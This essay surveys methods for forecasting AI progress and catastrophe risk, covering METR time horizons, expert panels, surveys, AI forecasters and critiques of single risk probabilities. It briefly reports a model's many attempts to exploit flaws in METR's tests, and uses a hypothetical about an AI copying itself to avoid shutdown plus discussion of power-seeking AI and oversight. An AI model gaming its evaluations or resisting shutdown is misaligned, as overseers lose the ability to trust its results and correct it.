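A trend is only as reliable as the test used to measure it, and AI tests quickly become too easy. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models solve nearly everything in them. Scores can't rise above 100 per cent, so the trend flattens even if ability is still growing. On METR's scale, the estimates instead become less certain. When a model solves some of the hardest tasks, few remain to set an upper limit on its horizon, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. METR warned in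 May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As Marcus notes, horizons at 80 per cent success were further from the limit of what the test could measure, so forecasters had a practical reason to prefer that figure.

Contamination occurs when test questions get into the training data, so that a model can remember answers instead of working them out. If a model can solve 60 per cent of unfamiliar questions and has memorised 20 of the answers on a 100-question test, it will score about 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. A successor that is no more capable but has memorised 40 will score about 76, and anyone plotting the two scores will see progress. Sarma and colleagues found documented contamination in widely used tests. They recommend keeping questions secret and writing new ones every month, which helps but makes it harder to join the scores into one long trend.

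Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the model's many attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the length of the tasks without knowing whether the model would do them honestly.

### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score them. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that we can't learn much of substance from the chart, because such tasks are too unlike real work and the sample of people who did them was too small and biased. METR accepts much of the point about realism. It says that an eight-hour horizon resembles what a newcomer to a project could do in eight hours, and that agents do markedly worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

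*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Performance on tasks with checkable answers was still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

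AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

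In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the benchmark trends are badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By his calculation, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR compares agents with outsiders, and an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as they are. Naam thinks this doesn't explain the whole gap, which he says is widening.

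OpenAI's figures for longer tasks seem to support the trend better. Its agents had a 23 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours in March, and a 35 per cent success rate on tasks twice as long in October. At that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam's complaint about slow growth is about the length of task agents can complete with 80 per cent success. A company deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised should therefore give little weight to METR's task-length figures, while one whose staff check every result has more reason to expect steady gains.

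## The view that structured judgement can fill the gaps

No trend line shows when AI will match the best human professionals, and no theorem gives the odds that it will cause a catastrophe, but governments and companies act on beliefs about both. Supporters of structured judgement want other people to be able to check those beliefs, so they put the same carefully defined questions to many people, reward accurate answers, and combine the results.

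Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.31. The average of their forecasts is 50 per cent, which scores 0.25. In general,

score of the average forecast = average individual score − variance of the forecasts

so the average forecast never does worse than the average forecaster. It offers no protection against a mistake that everyone makes. If all three people had said 20 per cent, the variance would be zero and their average would be as wrong as they were.

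### The same question in different words

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

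These dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The gap was more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys as well. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last. Thinking of such a job first probably leads people to give a later date for all occupations.

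The form of the answer also mattered. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and supplied the years, while the other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers also asked people what fraction of the way to human level their own area had come during their careers, and projected that rate forward to produce a third kind of estimate.

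| What respondents estimated | Years from 2023 to a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Every task, when they supplied the years | 17 |
| Every task, when they supplied the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task, both forms combined | 24 |
| Every occupation, both forms combined | 93 |
| Human level in their own area, projected from progress so far | 19 (median projection) |

The widely quoted estimate of 2047 therefore combines two quite different answers, and it would have changed if more people had received one form of the question than the other.

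Wording made less difference to the survey's questions about extinction. Across three versions, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents gave more than a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The public may be easier to sway. In an earlier study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates who saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning, gave a median estimate of 1 in 15 million for the risk of extinction from AI. That was nearly six orders of magnitude below the answers of people who saw no examples.

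A forecaster who wants a date from such surveys should treat the spread between wordings as a minimum margin of error. Changes in the answers to the same wording are more informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues put little trust in the dates themselves, but they consider the shift towards earlier dates a robust signal because it appears across definitions and methods. However, the methods are less independent than they look, because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and everyone making forecasts had heard of it.

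### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to avoid some weaknesses of one-off surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 specialists (computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers), 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts on many subjects) and about 1,400 members of the public.

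Panellists answer five or six questions a month. Each question comes with background data and detailed resolution criteria, and panellists write down their reasons. A specialist who completes every survey earns $2,000 a year, and accurate forecasters can also win prizes. The median specialist spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute plans to continue for at least three years and to repeat some questions annually to track how the same people's views change. It also hopes to learn whether panellists who accurately forecast the next year or two hold different views about the long run.

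Many LEAP questions ask for a range instead of a single number. A panellist gives a value that the outcome has a 25 per cent chance of falling below, and others for 50 and 75 per cent. This lets researchers split the total variation in two:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's forecasts

Across questions of this type, the two parts were almost equal, at 49 and 51 per cent. The median specialist expected generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of specialists expected 9 per cent or less and another quarter expected 30 per cent or more. Quoting only the median leaves out both the disagreement among specialists and each specialist's own uncertainty.

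The people who accept an invitation to forecast AI may differ from those who decline. Of the specialists who responded, 28 per cent had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8 per cent of respondents but 18 per cent of those invited. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to make the sample resemble the invitation list, and the main results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the traits they recorded had little effect, but weighting cannot correct for other differences between the two groups.

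In the survey of April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

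No instrument measures whether AGI exists, so LEAP leaves that decision to its own panel. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 80 per cent, with the specialist giving the year 2050 and the superforecaster 2047.

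People often shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which drops the condition. Someone who gave the median specialist's answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent. The median specialist also gave a 75 per cent chance of agreement by 2065 if it comes this century. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 per cent. On a straight line between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

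The panel can settle a question that a benchmark could not. But forecasters must then also predict how the panel will behave. Its members may change their standards, or take years to agree about a system that already meets the definition. The question also stays open until 2100, but the institute has planned only the first few years of the survey.

### Votes mistaken for probabilities

A forecast about the panel can easily be mistaken for a forecast about the world, as a question from the first survey shows. The question described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields. It asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The original white paper, however, said that the average specialist saw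 a 23 per cent chance that the world would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28 per cent chance that it would be closest to the slow one.

The two numbers can differ a great deal. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress is either rapid or not. LEAP scores such answers by their squared error, so a panellist does best by reporting the average share that he or she expects:

best answer = P(rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it is + P(not rapid) × share choosing "rapid" if it isn't

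One panellist might give rapid progress a 10 per cent chance and expect 80 per cent of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15 per cent if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 21.5 per cent. Another gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance and expects shares of 60 and 5 per cent. His best answer is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, which is also 21.5 per cent. Nobody could tell from these answers that he considers rapid progress three times as likely as she does.

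After readers pointed out the error, the institute corrected the text to say that the average specialist expected 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The published averages still probably mix answers to two different questions, because the question ran to more than three pages and at least one superforecaster later said that he had misread it. The question also asked for the "closest" scenario, so panellists had to pick one of the three even if none of them fitted. Even the slow scenario was fairly ambitious, with robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes.

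The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may not agree on which scenario came true, but anyone will be able to count the panel's choices and score the forecasts. It could have kept that advantage and asked for each panellist's own probability in a separate question. The error affected one of the eighteen questions.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions will go unanswered for decades, and others, such as how many people would have died under a policy that nobody adopted, can never be answered by observation. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed rewarding people on such questions for predicting what other forecasters will say. As the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains, several teams work separately, and each earns more the closer its answer is to the others'. A team that expects the others to aim for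 the truth does best by aiming for it too.

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned people to earn money for accuracy, to earn it for matching other forecasters, or to a control group with neither incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reports that the matching group also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as the accuracy group. But it also notes that the matching group was predicting the forecasts of separately recruited superforecasters, a target of known quality, whereas the full method has two groups predicting each other.

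In the second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Astral Codex Ten notes that the teams agreed, but that their agreement doesn't show they were right.

Comparing forecasters with one another can also help identify skilled people sooner. A single outcome is a noisy test, since a forecast of 70 per cent may have been exactly right even if the event doesn't happen. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* describes comparing forecasts with a group's combined forecast instead, which researchers can do without waiting for the outcome. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that such methods evaluate forecasters almost as well as scoring them on actual outcomes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose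 extending the approach to judgements about which questions are worth asking, which explanations are insightful and which measures would reduce a risk most.

This works only if the group's answer is close to the truth. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 30 per cent, but nearly everyone believes it is 5 per cent. A forecaster who correctly reports 30 per cent incurs a penalty of (0.30 − 0.05)², or 0.0625, while one who reports 5 per cent incurs none. Shared errors of this size are presumably rare on ordinary questions, and the experiments suggest that matching the group and being accurate go together. But nobody has a record showing whether the group is usually right about the long-run effects of AI, so a good score on those questions is mainly evidence that a forecaster understands other forecasters. None of LEAP's first three surveys settled a question this way, though the institute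 plans to try it.

### Searching for cruxes

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views on AI risk worked together to find out why well-informed people disagree about it so much. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

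The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the world's population below a million or its economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. At the start, the sceptics' median forecast was 0.10 per cent and the concerned group's was 25 per cent. Over eight weeks they read background material and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 per cent. The debate explained little of even this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

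The groups also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the participants' minds. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, and they judged each by how much its answer should narrow the gap on average. Suppose, for example, that the question is whether evaluators will find that an AI system can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. A concerned person gives this a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic 20 per cent.

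| | Concerned person's risk estimate | Sceptic's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 24% | 3% | 21 points |
| If they don't | 14% | 0.5% | 13.5 points |

If the true chance of a positive finding is halfway between their estimates, at 40 per cent, the expected gap is 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 13.5, or 16.5 points, which is 2.5 points less than the original 19. A positive finding would alarm both people and widen the gap to 21 points. If they had agreed on the chance of that finding, the expected gap would have stayed at 19, because people with consistent beliefs cannot expect their own estimates to move in a particular direction. A good crux therefore needs two people who expect different answers and who would both change their estimates in response.

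The real participants' best shared crux was of this kind, about whether METR or a similar group would find such dangerous abilities by 2030. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 per cent. Near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities were weak cruxes. The concerned group would have learned most from questions about the progress of alignment research, and the sceptics from demonstrations of AI seeking power or the development of lethal technologies. Evidence that changed one group's forecasts would therefore often leave the other's unchanged.

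The two groups agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both groups' median forecasts gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. The sceptics put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. These outcomes included extinction, huge losses of population and very low well-being. The groups differed most on speed. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding what happens was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

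This disagreement stemmed from a dispute about method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to settle which starting point is better. The institute chose people because they disagreed, and 22 participants are too few to represent either camp, so the project is better evidence about why the dispute persists than about the size of the risk. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which makes misunderstanding, a common explanation for the dispute, less plausible.

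### AI forecasters

Panels are slow and expensive, and AI systems can now do some of the same work. In 2026 they caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, such as who will win an election. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised systems equalled or beat the top human forecasters on two standard tests, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind. The tests were ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, and the Metaculus Cup, a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus.

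Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) raises several doubts about the first test. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its points are specific. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, with a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Many questions concern weather, sport and financial prices, where quick access to data matters more than judgement. Researchers also test several systems every two weeks, so one may pass by luck. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in twenty independent attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

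Success on everyday questions may not carry over to scientific progress, which is closer to what people want to know about AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, built a test from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. They gave six models questions about advances made after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 was right 79 per cent of the time when asked which of four technical approaches would succeed. But when asked whether an advance would happen at all, no model was right more than 53 per cent of the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 57 per cent of the time. All six models also tended to predict that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by an average of nine and a half months.

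Wu and colleagues tested models older than today's best, and without the extra software that specialised forecasting systems use, so newer systems may do better. Their questions were also very narrow. One was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of opioid strengthened pain relief in mice without further side effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that they would not, on the reasonable grounds that so specific a finding was unlikely.

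Human and AI forecasters may make the same mistake about AI itself. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the best forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of its examples, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Some specialists don't find this record odd, because unlikely events sometimes happen and AI abilities tend to advance together, so several misses may count as only one. But if AI forecasters have learned from human ones to expect slow change, averaging their forecasts will not remove the error. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much either. Specialists at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that the forecaster then raises every estimate related to AI without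 working out what would follow from faster progress.

### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

A government deciding what to do about AI needs more than the probability of a disaster. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasters should ask how outcomes would vary with policy, because knowing that a risk is 20 per cent does not show whether a given measure would reduce it. LEAP has begun to ask conditional questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), specialists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives their median estimates.

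| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At most one row of this table can ever be scored, and neither can if progress turns out to be moderate. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference as roughly a fivefold increase in risk, which fits the two later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. This does not mean that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth, because a world with rapid progress may also be one where countries are racing each other and rules are weak, and those conditions would be dangerous in their own right. The institute says only that the comparison partially identifies the added risk.

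The same problem arises with policy. Suppose forecasters expect more AI accidents in countries that require licences for powerful models. This is probably because governments introduce licences when accidents are already increasing, rather than because licences cause accidents. The conditional forecast would be correct, but anyone who read it as advice would draw the wrong conclusion. Forecasters can reduce the error by adding conditions, such as the number of accidents in the previous year. Ten yes-or-no conditions create 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for a machine. At least one company already tries something similar, though no published study shows how well it works.

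Astral Codex Ten reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but the specialists the blog consulted thought they were still behind top superforecasters. To test causal forecasts, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times to measure that decision's true effect. They can't do this with a real country. Success in Freeciv would show that an AI forecaster can tell causes from associations, but not that it knows enough about politics to do so for an AI policy.

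Long-range forecasts are even harder to test, since few researchers or funders will wait fifty years for a result. Astral Codex Ten identifies one study that checked forecasts after twenty-five years, and its forecasters were human. Researchers could avoid the wait by building an AI system with no knowledge of events after some past date, asking it to forecast the decades that followed, and scoring its answers immediately. The system would need enough training text to forecast well, with no trace of later events, and far less text is available for a date fifty years ago.

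## The view that uncertain forecasts should not be reduced to a probability

Even careful forecasting exercises can produce very different estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, the final median estimate was 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and 20 per cent among the concerned group. A government could average the two or choose the group it trusts more. Some critics think it should do neither, because nobody has shown that either number is better than a guess. They would rather describe the uncertainty in some other way and look for plans that make sense across the whole range.

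### Three ways to justify a risk estimate

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ask for the evidence behind estimates of AI risk, just as readers would if the two gave aliens an 80 per cent chance of landing on Earth within ten years. They argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deriving the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

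Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers. A different choice of data might change the estimate by about 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of one. They grant that every choice of reference class relies on intuition, so the two cases differ only in degree, but they consider the difference very large.

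Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against putting probabilities on uncertain forecasts, cites the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that forecasters still face the problem of choosing a reference class when they treat a probability as a personal degree of belief. They have to decide whether extinction by AI is a case of a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number.

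Theory can supply a probability for an event nobody has observed, such as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and they can use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests and some physics indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technical progress and how governments will respond to it. Some forecasters have assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, that does not settle whether people would lose control of the system.

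Forecasters are left with judgement, and their judgements differ enormously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an even wider spread among 1,321 AI researchers, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent. Most language models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, averaging about 10. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they learned from much of the same text, which probably includes people's published estimates. The typical estimate also rose with the model's price, from 7 to 13 per cent, and nobody can tell whether the more expensive models were closer to the truth.

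### Track records and rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that being right about other things is not enough to make a forecaster trustworthy about rare dangers, because ordinary scores do not show whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other never goes below 1 per cent, even for a danger with a one-in-a-million chance. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, the second forecaster misstates the probability of only one event in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point. They calculate that the Brier score would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably which forecaster is better.

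A better test of whether a forecaster overestimates small probabilities would ask only about events that the forecaster considers rare. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so a few hundred questions are enough to cast doubt on them. The test would still not show whether the forecaster exaggerates the danger from AI, because skill at forecasting rare storms or bankruptcies may not carry over. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens were about to land, the record would not make the announcement credible. Narayanan and Kapoor also make this point about skill not carrying over, and it is stronger than their point about scoring.

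### What governments owe the people they restrict

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is limited to public policy. They don't object to academic research that forecasts AI catastrophe, or to companies using such forecasts, and they would let governments use forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs. Their objection is partly political, because they think a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, especially if the restriction burdens some much more than others. If a government restricted the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify, it would have to justify this to the companies that rely on them, and a forecaster's hunch would be a weak justification.

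*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that rough and contested probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had warned against launching in the cold, though they had no large statistical trials. The comparison supports acting on rough evidence, but the engineers had far better evidence than anyone has about an unbuilt system, because they had seen damaged seals from earlier flights of the same design.

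Uncertainty also counts against confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a democracy but doesn't show that the risk is small. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that it is unreasonable to dismiss AI risk, whether out of confidence that it is negligible or a belief that we should ignore it even if it isn't.

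Another reader pointed out that the probability of disaster depends on how much people are expected to do to prevent it, which is a problem for both sides. If astronomers were certain to find and divert every dangerous asteroid, that probability would be close to zero, but this would be no reason to close the observatories. Forecasters can calculate the asteroid risk by assuming that people do nothing. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable just to sell them. Two forecasters who assume different amounts of this ordinary safety work may give different probabilities without disagreeing about the technology.

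### Multiplying premises

Many people estimate the risk by breaking an argument into premises and multiplying their probabilities. A common version has six:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act powerfully in the world.
2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the aims we want are much harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use.
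4. Some systems with the wrong aims seek power over people.
5. They end up disempowering humanity as a whole.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

If someone gives each of six premises an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that multiplying conditional probabilities in this way doesn't require the events to be independent.

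The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turned the method around and asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They proposed four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** science never produces AI powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would produce it.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
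- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying us.

On this account, AI destroys humanity only if all four stories fail. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

The choice of method can therefore influence the answer. Someone who distrusts speculation may arrive at a low risk by giving every premise about danger a modest probability, or at a high risk by being equally doubtful about every story of survival. Splitting one of the six premises in two and giving each half 80 per cent lowers the result from 26 to 21 per cent without any new evidence. Disagreements about each step also compound. If each survival story has a 50 per cent chance of failing instead of 90, the risk falls from 66 to 6.25 per cent.

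### Stories missing from the list

The philosopher Leonard Dung objects that Cappelen and colleagues may have left out ways to survive. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, and none could destroy humanity alone because the others would stop it. If this had a 20 per cent chance of saving us when the other four stories failed, the 66 per cent risk estimate would fall to about 52 per cent. Dung therefore treats the result of the survival method as an upper bound on the risk.

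A chain of premises has the opposite weakness, because disaster might come by a route that the chain leaves out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of people gradually and permanently losing power without any sudden catastrophe. Leaving that route out of the sum treats its probability as zero. Dung suggests using premises to set a lower bound and survival stories to set an upper bound, then comparing the two. If someone gives each of six premises 80 per cent and each of four survival stories 50 per cent, for the same outcome and period, the lower bound is 26 per cent and the upper bound is 6.25 per cent, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. This is a useful check, but both bounds depend on the estimates, and a person who overrates every premise can get a "lower bound" well above the true risk.

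Cappelen and colleagues accept that their result is an upper bound on the risk and are willing to add a fifth story, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter, where some other reason is possible but unlikely. The analogy is weak because we know why people miss parties only from seeing many people miss them, and nobody has seen a civilisation survive superintelligence.

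One could add a catch-all for unknown stories, but its probability would be arbitrary. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, starts with four stories that each have an even chance of success, which gives a risk of 6.25 per cent. Adding a catch-all with an even chance of success lowers the risk to 3.1 per cent. If the catch-all contained four separate stories, each with an even chance, the risk would be 0.5⁸, or 0.39 per cent. Grossi concludes that we probably can't justify even a range, let alone a single number.

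### Steps that fail together

Grossi also shows how easily people misjudge a step that depends on earlier ones. Overseeing powerful AI will probably require help from other, trustworthy AI systems. If alignment has failed, that kind of oversight fails too. Suppose that half of oversight's 50 per cent chance of success relied on aligned AI. Losing that half raises oversight's chance of failure from 50 to 75 per cent, and the overall risk from 6.25 to 9.4 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities is still valid, but the figure for oversight has to assume that alignment has already failed.

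Effort spent on one scenario may also worsen the outcome in another. Grossi imagines a ban that cuts off research funding but fails to stop someone from eventually building a powerful system. People would then have to oversee it with outdated methods.

The problem is worse if people estimate each step on its own, without assuming anything about the others. Multiplying the results is then valid only if the steps are independent. If nobody knows how they are related, the same estimates allow a wide range:

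| Chain | Chance of each step on its own | Product | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six premises hold | 80% | 26% | 0 to 80% |
| All four survival stories fail | 90% | 66% | 60 to 90% |

The top of each range applies if the steps always happen together, for instance because they share a cause. The bottom applies if the cases where one step doesn't happen overlap as little as possible with the cases where another doesn't.

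### Belief and plausibility

Standard definitions of risk include probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety guide that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. But Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, wants to replace probability in the definition with uncertainty. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, quotes Aven and applies the idea to AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.

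Lohn's main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three different questions about the next roll have different answers:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? You know of one star on six sides, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How far does the evidence leave a star possible? Four sides could have one, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
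- How likely is a star? If the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility, 3/6, measures ignorance. It would disappear if you saw the other sides, but the roll would remain random.

A single probability can hide this difference. An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance might be 25 per cent confident that it will happen and 75 per cent confident that it won't. Or the expert might have 0.1 per cent confidence in catastrophe, 0.3 per cent in its absence, and no idea about the remaining 99.6 per cent. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the confidence in catastrophe by the total confidence in either outcome, which gives one quarter in both cases. By this method, a sceptic with a probability of 0.1 per cent and a worried expert with one of 25 per cent could have the same Belief in catastrophe but disagree about how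 strong the evidence against it is.

The conversion fails, however, when someone has weak evidence for catastrophe and none against it. All of the person's confidence is then in catastrophe, so the formula gives a probability of 100 per cent, no matter how weak the evidence is.

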